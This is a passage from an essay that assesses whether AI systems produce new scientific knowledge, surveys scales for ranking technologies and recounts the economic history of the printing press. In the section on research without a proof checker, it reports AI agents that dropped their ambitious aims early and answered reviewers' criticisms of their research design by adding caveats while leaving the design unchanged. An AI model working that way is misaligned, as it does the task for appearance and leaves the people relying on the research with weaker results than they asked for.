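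Companies rarely publish figures like these. In August OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the computing needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in all. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI spent on problems Astra failed to solve.

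The two benchmark solutions do well on most of the checks. A proof checker maintained by Lean's developers accepted them, and nobody knew of a solution to either problem in August. Bloom judged the problems important before Astra solved them, so the results could not have influenced his judgment. Astra chose its own methods, though not the problems. It is less clear whether the proofs contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small tweak to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may need time to tell such a tweak from a new idea.

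The benchmark may also underrate the models, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May, its argument was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Bloom had criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI, yet he and Adamczewski describe that result and two others as a watershed for AI in mathematics.

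By 29 October, humans or machines had already solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

Like the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is to determine whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that it can.

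OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. It started with easier questions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then assigned roughly 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and had a proof after 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. Alpöge and Buckmaster's result turned out to be about a version of the Euler equations, and OpenAI acknowledged that they had solved that problem first.

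People therefore chose the problem, partly because of a rumour that human mathematicians had made a breakthrough in a related area, and the agents found the proof.

The proof's correctness was in doubt at first. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted OpenAI's press call with the Lean proofs that Alpöge and Buckmaster had published. But OpenAI's announcement of the same date links to both a paper and a Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the matter as settled. By 22 September, mathematicians believed the proof to be technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it, but this is weak evidence against it, because the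 institute's rules require publication and then a wait of at least two years.

The proof is weakest on explanation. It fills 166 dense pages, and James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much", though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Buckmaster had hoped that deeper insight into the equations would give mathematicians new tools for understanding complicated flows. Mathematicians now know that the equations can break down, but they don't yet have those tools. If people eventually extract some from the proof, part of the explanation will be their own work.

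In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The company warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. For results with a Lean proof, mathematicians need only check that it proves the right statement. They will have to read and referee the other papers, which is a lot of work for several hundred papers.

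One model producing so many results is impressive, but nobody can work out a success rate without knowing how many problems OpenAI tried. Bloom's list helps a little because he finalized it in August. All sources together had solved 17 of his problems by late October, so the release can't have solved more than a quarter of the list. A quarter would still be far more than Astra's 3%, but we don't know how much money OpenAI spent on these problems, and it could have targeted them because the list was public.

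### The enzyme system

CRISPR is a defence system in which bacteria store fragments of viral DNA between short repeated sequences. Biologists turned it into a tool for editing genes. On 23 September Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found an enzyme system with similar repeats "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

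Anthropic's biologists told Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, about 950 agents went through more than 200,000 reverse transcriptase genes and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed and reported a string of repeats next to an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, humans carried out all the experiments that followed, and early results suggest that the system might be programmable, as CRISPR is.

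Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for years. He had used Claude for his research and had shared drafts of his dissertation and unpublished analyses with it. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, whose story Scripps News carried as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

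Mestre says that either information about his work reached the model in training or, more plausibly, people gave the search more prior knowledge and direction than Anthropic's account suggests. He doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work. Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' transcripts, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his material. The groups may also have reached the finding independently. Others were evidently looking in the same area, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned that a Stanford team had described a comparable but distinct system.

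If Mestre is right that his group knew of the system first, the finding wasn't new, even if Anthropic did nothing wrong. But rediscovering something independently takes much the same ability as discovering it first, so whether Claude had help matters more for judging its ability than who was first. Anthropic could do much to settle whether it had help by letting outsiders examine the prompts, the agents' logs and the training data.

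No one disputes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims only that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and a second protein beside the enzyme as parts of one system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

Nobody knows what the CRISPR-like system does, so it is too early to say whether it matters. Bonnie Berger of MIT says in TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR* that scientists find interesting patterns in sequences fairly often, and that the bottleneck is working out their function. Working out CRISPR's function took about 20 years.

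Outside scientists disagree about how independently Claude worked. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that the agents had to use their own judgment about what was interesting, which he called a real shift. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said that AI is good at finding needles in haystacks but not at imaginative breakthroughs. Both seem right about this case, because the agents decided which lead to follow, but experts had chosen where they would search.

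### Research with no proof checker

An AI agent working on a mathematical proof can submit it to Lean, a proof checker, to learn whether it is finished. Most research has no such check, so researchers have to judge for themselves whether their evidence is good enough.

Peer review, the obvious substitute, is unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A company could therefore submit many machine-written papers and announce only those that got in. In 2025, a conference workshop accepted one of three submissions from Sakana's AI Scientist.

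Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the papers' authors to review what it wrote. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for experiments, and web access. It couldn't look up the researchers' findings because they weren't online yet.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Originality was not the worst problem, with marks of 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents proposed directions much like the human authors' but rejected them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out faults in the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They finished with more than half of their credit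 for the model unspent.

The study is small, covering two papers in one field. The reviewers knew that a machine had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and got similar results, so the failures weren't limited to one model. But both models are older than Astra, and neither is the system that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. The study is therefore good evidence about the systems of mid-2026 but weak evidence about later ones.

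### AlphaFold and the case that the definition is too weak

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for it. Scripps News attributes its strength to training on a narrow, specialised dataset that scientists had built up over decades. If correctly predicting an unknown structure counts as generating new scientific knowledge, AlphaFold has generated a great deal of it and would be an AGI under the science definition, even though it can't write a letter or run a laboratory.

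One reply is that AlphaFold only predicts a protein's structure without explaining why it folds that way, and that people chose the problem. This reply works, but the same standard would exclude much respectable human science, which often consists of measuring what somebody else wanted measured. It would also exclude the Navier–Stokes proof, at least until someone can learn from it.

Another reply is to require discoveries in many fields. That excludes AlphaFold for the right reason, that it isn't general. But an evaluator would then have to decide which fields count, how many are needed and how important the discoveries must be. Any-task tests raise the same difficulties, and the main attraction of the science definition was avoiding them.

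### People who never discover anything

Most people never make a scientific discovery, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the scientific method originated only once, in seventeenth-century Europe. People in the thirteenth century had the same kind of brain. Requiring AGI to do science therefore sets a standard that nearly all humans in history did not meet.

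Deutsch's version allows an answer, because he counts understanding as created whenever someone comes to understand something for themselves. A child who works out why her shadow gets longer in the evening has created an explanation, even though millions of people had already worked it out. On this view, people share the ability to create explanations but differ in what they have discovered. This is a good answer, but it makes testing harder, because evaluators would have to look for explanations that are new to the system rather than results that are new to the world. That is nearly impossible when the system has already read most of the world's explanations.

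One could also require AGI to match the best scientists instead of ordinary people. That is consistent, but it sets the standard close to superintelligence.

Hassabis said that a system that derived relativity would be AGI, but he didn't say that a system had to derive it to qualify. His wording suggests a better answer to the objection that most people couldn't pass the test, because failing it wouldn't rule out general intelligence. AlphaFold is then the more serious objection. It is a narrow system that has made discoveries, so a discovery can prove AGI only if it is of a kind that no narrow system could make. Deriving general relativity from the physics of 1911 might qualify, but solving one open problem in mathematics probably doesn't.

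### The verdict on present systems

If new scientific knowledge means a correct result that nobody had before, AI systems are already producing it in mathematics. Astra has done so without human help, on problems that Bloom chose in advance for their importance, and OpenAI's unreleased model has done so on a larger scale. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is a greater result, but Alpöge and Claude produced it together, so it is weaker evidence of what Claude can do by itself. Outside mathematics, the best example is a pattern in viral DNA, but its function is unknown and researchers dispute whether it is new.

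Specialists had tried and failed to solve most of the problems on Bloom's list, which makes it hard to accept Goertzel's claim that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. His other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark, may still be right, because its proofs could be clever combinations of known methods. But human mathematicians publish many proofs of that kind, and Tao counts some such recombination as legitimate research-level mathematics.

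No current system has shown that it can do the whole job of an artificial scientist. OpenAI's model proves theorems, Claude's agents spotted a pattern that people then investigated in the laboratory, and Opus 4.8 did the engineering but not the thinking for two papers. These achievements belong to different systems, so they aren't evidence of one general scientist. No lab appears to have claimed that its system passes Hassabis's test. By Deutsch's standard, the Navier–Stokes proof is a poor candidate until somebody understands it.

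Someone who calls Astra an AGI because it has solved open problems has to explain why AlphaFold wasn't one. The obvious answer, that Astra can also do many other things, relies on the any-task definition.

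## Scales for ranking technologies by their consequences

The other claim about AGI is that its arrival would rank with the printing press or nuclear fission. Nobody can judge that claim without choosing a scale. Sundar Pichai's remark that AI is more profound than fire or electricity shows how much the choice matters. On one of the four scales below, fire is one level above electricity and each level counts for ten times the one beneath it, so saying that AI surpasses fire is a much larger claim than saying that it surpasses electricity.

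### General-purpose technologies

Economists often ask whether a technology is general-purpose, an idea that goes back to a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) uses a later definition by Richard Lipsey and colleagues. Under this definition, the technology must start with much room for improvement. Eventually it must be widely used, have many uses, and have many spillovers, which are effects beyond the people who make or use it.

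Electricity, the steam engine and the computer meet all four conditions. Nearly everyone has a zip fastener, but it doesn't meet them all, because it does a single job and has few spillovers.

A technology can take a long time to raise productivity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that productivity often rises only after people have developed many complementary inventions, so an economist who measures too early will find little effect. By 2019 several economists were already arguing that AI was at this early stage.

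The test of whether a technology is general-purpose is useful for studying economic growth, because a technology with many uses can raise productivity in many industries. But it gives only a yes or no, so it can't show whether railways or electricity, which both pass, mattered more. Nuclear technology fails the test because few people regard nuclear weapons or nuclear power as general-purpose, even though the weapons transformed war and diplomacy.

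The general-purpose technology test is also easy for AGI to pass. A machine that could do nearly any human task would by definition have many uses, so calling it a general-purpose technology adds only that people would use it widely and that its use would affect others.

### Three levels of irreversible change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted a scale with room for nuclear weapons. They propose three levels for AI, each with a comparison from history.

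| Level | Kind of change | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | practically irreversible, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative | practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | also extreme enough to change the measures of human progress and well-being radically | the agricultural and industrial revolutions |

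A change is practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Electricity passes this test because getting rid of it now would disrupt hospitals and trade so badly that huge numbers of people would probably die. Nuclear weapons changed what great powers can expect from a war with one another, and this change is practically irreversible because even if a country dismantled its own warheads, its rivals would still know how to build them.

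Irreversibility alone is a poor guide to importance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems, which can do serious harm, because they think society can largely undo it. Yet their examples of lock-in include the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and is very unlikely to change, though many people think the layout is bad. The ranking therefore has to depend on how broad and extreme a change is. But the definition of the lowest level requires only irreversible change in one domain, so strictly speaking the keyboard could be ranked at the same level as the atomic bomb. They evidently mean something bigger, since they write elsewhere of an "extreme impact" on an important part of life.

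The top level is easier to check because it refers to things historians have tried to measure. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot economic output and war-making capacity over about 4,000 years, and both curves turn sharply upwards at the industrial revolution. They find no clear evidence that any single technology has caused a change of that size by itself. Steam power is the obvious candidate, but historians don't agree that it was enough. If AGI belonged on this level, it would be the first technology to reach it alone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest avoiding this problem by treating AI as a method that produces a whole cluster of technologies.

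An AI system belongs on a level if it has the *potential* to cause that kind of change, so it can be classified before its effects are known. The placement of nuclear weapons on the lowest level fits badly with this rule, because it reflects what they have done so far. A large nuclear war could affect most aspects of life and would certainly show up in the measures of well-being, so by their potential the weapons arguably belong on the top level.

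A technology does not have to move through the levels in order. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that nuclear weapons did not lead, at least directly, to anything more broadly transformative. They also think AI could have radical effects without having lesser ones first, which would give governments much less warning.

### Jumps measured in years

A technology can also stand out for how suddenly it arrives. The method in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is to take a record of progress, such as the height of the tallest building, and work out how many years early a new point on it came. If past progress was steady, the formula is:

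jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

AI Impacts measures a jump in technology, or discontinuity, by how many years ahead of the previous rate of progress it is. Suppose the record for sorting letters was 1,000 an hour and had been rising by 20 an hour every year. Ten years later, somebody builds a machine that sorts 5,000 an hour. The gain of 4,000 equals 200 years of progress at the old rate, but ten of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 190 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

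The answer depends on which earlier trend one assumes. If the record had been growing by 2% a year, it would also have been rising by 20 letters a year when it stood at 1,000. But with 2% annual growth it would have reached 5,000 after 81 years, so the jump is equivalent to only 71 years of progress and no longer counts as large.

The same thing happens with real data. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculates that it was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, using British warships as a stand-in for ships in general. But those warships had been growing faster and faster, and if that acceleration is projected forward, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

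To allow for this, Grace also judges by eye whether each jump is clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend. She finds ten events that caused jumps both large and clear. They include the first nuclear weapons, which brought about 7,000 years' worth of progress in explosive energy for a given weight. The printing press isn't among them, because the jump in book production was not much bigger than others in nearby centuries.

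This scale is good for judging how much warning people will get, and it may help predict what happens next. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be a sign of more fast progress, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The figures can't show how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them.

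The scale doesn't measure whether a jump mattered. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Germany's Paris Gun, used in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it carried a small payload and was only accurate enough to hit a city. Penicillin, on the other hand, did not cause even a ten-year jump in progress at reducing American deaths from syphilis, partly because an effective (though very unpleasant) treatment already existed.

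One invention can also have different scores for different uses. The first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time for a short message from more than a week to less than a day, but it transmitted so slowly that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Measuring AGI this way requires a long record of earlier progress to compare it with. Chess programs have such a record, and AI Impacts found no jump in their ratings between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of normal progress. Newer benchmarks have too short a history to establish what normal progress would have been. ARC-AGI-3, for example, was less than six months old when GPT-6 Astra got its high scores.

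### The Technological Richter Scale

The statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies from 1 to 10 in his book *On the Edge*. Mowshowitz quotes the definitions at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Level 1 is something like a half-formed thought in the shower, and level 4 is an invention that somebody pays for. The upper levels are relevant to artificial general intelligence.

| Level | Technology of the | Silver's examples |
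| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | month | a leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | year | Post-it notes, the video recorder |
| 7 | decade | credit cards, social media |
| 8 | century | cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | millennium | fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | epoch | AI taking over humanity's dominant position on Earth |

Silver borrows two features from the scale for earthquakes. Each level is ten times as powerful as the one below, and events at each level are about ten times rarer.

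He calls nuclear weapons "something of an odd case" at level 9. People who live under a superpower's protection may hardly notice them from day to day, but they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, and he ranks them by expected value, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. So a 1% chance of a war that kills a billion people counts as ten million deaths, even if the war never happens.

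The scale is easy to use because its examples are familiar, and it puts technologies of every kind on one list. Its main weakness is that it has no unit. Seismologists can measure ground movement, but a technology's level is a matter of opinion. Silver put the blockchain, the record-keeping method behind Bitcoin, in the 7s along with credit cards. Mowshowitz thought this absurd and ran a poll comparing it with inventions Silver had put at level 6. The blockchain lost so badly that he moved it to a low 6 at best. Each level is worth a factor of ten, so this is a big disagreement about a technology that already exists.

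A level also doesn't show whether the effects were good or bad. Silver expects AI at level 10 to turn out either extremely well or extremely badly.

### Where printing and fission fall

The next table places the two technologies on all four scales. Entries with "probably" come from applying the definitions to printing, and the rest follow the placements described above.

| Scale | Printing press | Nuclear fission |
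| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose technology | probably, though it has fewer uses than electricity | no |
| Three levels of transformative change | probably the middle level | the lowest level, for weapons |
| Discontinuity | no clear jump | a large, clear jump in explosive energy, for weapons |
| Technological Richter Scale | 9 | 9, for weapons |

Printing ranks at least as high as fission on every scale except the one for suddenness. The two tie only on the Technological Richter Scale, which rates printing on its actual effects and nuclear weapons largely on their potential effects.

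The scales even put technologies in different orders. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place electricity above nuclear weapons, and Silver places it below them. Comparing AGI to nuclear fission is therefore a smaller claim than comparing it to electricity on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, but a bigger one on Silver's. Most of the entries for fission are about weapons. Nuclear power stations would rank lower on Silver's scale, because his argument for level 9 depends on the danger to humanity.

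### Transformative AI

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined a category of AI by the consequences it would have. He used "transformative AI" to mean potential future AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

Transformative AI ranks with the industrial revolution by definition. It is still an open question whether anyone will build an AI with effects on that scale, and whether AGI would have them.

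The term "transformative AI" is still useful because it lets people discuss enormous effects without first agreeing on what intelligence is. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think many separate AI services, none of them as versatile as a person, could together replace most current jobs. That could be transformative AI without AGI. AGI could also exist without being transformative, if it cost too much to run or the law kept it off the market.

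Others have since used the term for smaller changes. In 2018 Allan Dafoe defined it as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", without specifying how radical the changes must be. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count an AI with effects like electricity's as transformative, while Karnofsky meant what they call radically transformative AI. People who agree that transformative AI is coming may therefore expect very different effects.

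Some definitions try to be more exact. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* describes one that AI would meet by accounting for most full-time jobs worldwide, more than half of all wages, or both. AI could also meet it by independently making major scientific discoveries or engineering new technologies. These conditions resemble the any-task and science definitions of AGI, but they require AI to have done the work, not just to be capable of it.

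A share of wages is much easier to measure than a resemblance to the industrial revolution, but it could understate a technology's consequences. For example, a machine that did most of the world's work for almost nothing would account for a very small share of wages.

### What forecasters expect by 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute has used Silver's scale to ask its panel how much AI will matter. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the report on the first survey, contains the full question. In summer 2025, panelists gave a probability for each level from 5 to 10, based on how AI's net impact on human society by the end of 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026.

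| Level by 2040 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 (such as electricity) | 35% | 34% |
| 9 (such as agriculture) | 24% | 23% |
| 10 (such as the rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |

On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach at least level 9 by 2040 and a 30% chance that it would not get past level 7. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 experts had given level 9 or above a 32% chance.

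The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the forecasts of people who answered both times. The experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The level that superforecasters most often picked as likeliest rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026. About three-quarters of these respondents stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

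Members of the public expect less than the experts do. In 2025 they gave a 22% chance to level 9 or above, and their mean level has barely changed since, from 7.18 to 7.25. Because the scale has no unit, we can safely conclude only that the experts expect a larger effect, not that they expect one about six times as large, as the gap of 0.8 between the groups would imply if taken literally.

The institute says it won't score this question, which it calls "inherently subjective", and it gave prizes for well-explained answers. Since nobody will find out who was right, the forecasts are weaker evidence than the panel's predictions about things like electricity use, which can eventually be checked.

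Mowshowitz would also question how the experts spread their probabilities. Before GPT-5 existed, he thought that models of its generation would eventually reach at least level 8, even if progress then stopped. He argued that any substantial advance beyond them would reach level 9 and probably lead to machines smarter than people, and so to level 10. He found it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 and staying there, yet the experts think level 9 is more than twice as likely as level 10. The experts could be right if AI improves slowly, or if its effects lag behind its abilities. The 2040 deadline also favours their answer, since AI could be at level 9 then and reach level 10 later.

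The question's examples for level 9 were agriculture, the wheel and the Industrial Revolution, so the figure for that level is not quite a forecast that AI will rank with the printing press. Murphy and colleagues mention the press when they summarise the results, and Silver places it at level 9, but the panelists did not see it in the question. Some panelists made the comparison anyway, including one expert who wrote that AI might rival the printing press by giving ordinary people a level of intelligence, where the press had given them information. The question's examples did not include nuclear weapons either, so the survey shows even less about whether AI will rank with fission.

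The question covered AI of every kind, including systems that fall well short of AGI. In the same 2026 survey, the experts' median forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 on the institute's demanding definition (80% times 25%), well below the 35% they gave to level 9 or above by 2040. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 35% is an average and the 20% is the product of two medians. Still, the gap suggests that some experts think AI could rank with agriculture before anyone has built AGI.

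## What the printing press changed, and how far AGI resembles it

Silver ranks the printing press at level 9 for its effects, some of which economists have measured. The measured effects on books and certain cities are large, but nobody has found an effect on the productivity of whole economies. Historians also disagree about how much of what followed was due to the press.

### How movable type made copying cheap

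In 1450 scribes still copied most European books by hand. Printers could also stamp a page from a carved wooden block, but each new page needed a new block. Johannes Gutenberg of Mainz found a way to cast individual metal letters in large numbers. A printer could arrange them into a page, print as many sheets as he wanted, then reuse the letters for another page.

Setting up a page took longer than writing it out once, so printing saved money only on large numbers of copies. Our World in Data gives the example of the Ripoli Press in Florence, which charged three florins to produce 1,025 copies when a scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy. Each printed copy therefore cost about 340 times less.

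Buyers saved much less. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports that book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Paper was still expensive, a full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, and printers had to wait for a large print run to sell.

The technique was also hard to learn. Good type required an exact mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which the early printers kept secret. When one of Gutenberg's partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to take a press apart before the man's heirs could get it. The first known printed instructions for casting type date from 1540. Dittmar finds that 40 of the 100 largest cities had no press in 1500, although Brookings claims that every major European city had its own printers within half a century of the first press.

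### Counting the books

The standard figures for book production come from Buringh and Van Zanden's *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009). They estimated the number of manuscripts from a sample of surviving ones, correcting for places and periods the sample covers poorly. For printed books, they multiplied the number of titles in library catalogues by an estimated print run of about 100 copies in the 1450s and 500 by 1500. They found that production grew by about 1% a year over thirteen centuries. In 1550 alone, Western Europe produced about 3 million books, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century.

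AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* used these estimates to compare growth before and after the press. The doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. (The page's summary dates the press to 1492, although its own background section says about 1439. The slip doesn't affect the result, because the calculation splits the figures at 1500.)

A doubling time of 43 years means growth of only 1.6% a year, up from 0.7%, which is slow by modern standards. Over 300 years, however, production would have grown more than a hundredfold at the new rate, compared with about sevenfold at the old one.

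These numbers are rough. The manuscript estimates depend heavily on the corrections, and the printed totals are probably too low because many books have vanished without trace. Prices before the press are even less certain, since the English series contains only 32 price quotes from before 1450. That series seems to show an earlier drop in prices around 1350, when paper may have been replacing parchment in England, so some of the long fall in book prices may be due to paper.

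The press also changed what book production depended on. In the Middle Ages, the number of monasteries and universities and the size of towns explain almost 60% of the variation in book output per person. Buringh and Van Zanden argue that after 1450, cheaper books made learning to read more worthwhile, and that having more readers led to larger print runs, which lowered prices further.

### Cities with an early press

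Economists who looked for an effect of printing on national productivity or income found none, and one of them, Gregory Clark, called the effect "unmeasurably small". Books were a tiny part of the economy. Dittmar looked at cities instead, and used population as a sign of prosperity because hardly any records of city incomes exist. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants.

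By 1500 printers had set up in 205 cities. They may have chosen places that were about to grow anyway, so Dittmar looked at growth in the century before 1500, when most of these cities had no press for most of the time. He also used distance from Mainz, which had not predicted growth before the press. Cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early because nearly all the early printers were Germans, and most had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices.

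| Cities compared | Period | How much more the cities with early presses grew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1400–1500 | about 7%, which could be chance |
| All | 1500–1600 | about 20% |
| All, using distance from Mainz | 1500–1600 | about 78% |
| Sea ports only | 1500–1600 | about 300% |
| Cities without a sea port | 1500–1600 | about 10%, which could be chance |

Dittmar's abstract gives a figure of 60%, which lies between the two main estimates. The lower estimate, 20%, is safer to quote because the higher one's margin of error runs from almost no effect to a tripling in size. He repeated the test using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg instead of Mainz. None of them showed an effect, which makes it less likely that the Mainz result is an accident of geography.

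The benefit went mostly to ports. Dittmar attributes this to printers selling merchants what they needed, including hundreds of manuals on arithmetic, currency conversion and double-entry bookkeeping. Books were heavy and damp ruined them, so it helped to live in a city that printed them. Insuring and transporting 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

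By these estimates, printing accounts for between 18% and 68% of the growth of European cities in the sixteenth century. That range assumes that cities with presses didn't grow at the expense of cities without them. Dittmar offers evidence for this, but it is a strong assumption because cities grew by migration. Growth in a city's population also doesn't prove that the country as a whole got richer.

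### The Reformation

Gutenberg printed a papal bull in 1456, so the Church was using the press almost from the start. By 1515 Pope Leo X was worried enough to forbid publishing any book without the Church's approval, as Brookings recounts. Two years later Martin Luther began his attack on Church practices, and pamphlets in everyday language made him the first best-selling author.

Many historians think the Reformation could not have spread without the press. The Reformation may also have promoted printing, because Protestants created demand for print by urging ordinary people to read the Bible. Dittmar found only limited support for this. German-speaking cities near Luther's base in Wittenberg were not clearly more likely to acquire a press after 1517, though existing presses may have been busier.

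Dittmar and Seabold studied what printers produced in every European city with a press between 1454 and 1600. Cities that printed more Protestant material were more likely to change their institutions, and competition among printers predicted what they printed. To separate the effect of competition from that of local opinion, they used the deaths of printers, which changed the number of competitors for reasons unrelated to religion. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019) reports Dittmar's view that this competition may have done as much as the press itself to set off the Reformation and what came after.

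The political effects also undid some of the economic ones. During the Thirty Years' War, a largely religious conflict, the output of German presses fell by roughly 80%. Between 1500 and 1800, German cities with early presses grew less than those without.

### Whether print itself was the cause

Elizabeth Eisenstein argued for the importance of the press in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). A medieval scholar might see a handful of manuscripts on a subject, each with its own copying errors. Print gave hundreds of readers the same text, and they could compare several books, notice discrepancies and correct the next edition. In a passage that A Working Library reproduces, she disputes the claim that astronomers' data did not change until half a century after Copernicus died. She replies that print was transforming what any reader could consult during his lifetime, from 1473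 to 1543. Methods of charting the planets, mapping the earth and compiling bibliographies all changed radically before 1600.

Adrian Johns argues in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that people had to build the reliability that Eisenstein attributes to print itself. Early printers pirated one another's work and added errors of their own, so a reader had little reason to assume that two copies matched or that the author had approved either. In Johns's account, making print reliable took generations and depended on booksellers' reputations, the rules of the London printers' guild and the practices of learned societies.

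East Asia is a partial test of whether the technique alone was enough. Printing was common there from the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907, and both China and Korea had movable type well before Gutenberg. Yet Chinese printers kept using mainly woodblocks until the nineteenth century, and nothing like the Reformation followed. One common explanation is that Chinese type required thousands of different characters. Another is that publishers could store carved blocks and print a few dozen more copies when someone wanted them, so they had less need to risk a large print run. China still had a large book trade, but movable type did not transform it as it did Europe's.

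That history suggests that printing does not have the same results everywhere. Dittmar's figures still suggest that the press had an effect of its own, because he compared cities within the same countries, allowed for differences in their institutions, and found that those with presses grew faster. The press probably mattered a great deal where merchants and scholars could use it, which would also explain why ports gained so much more than other cities.

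### The comparison with AI at its strongest

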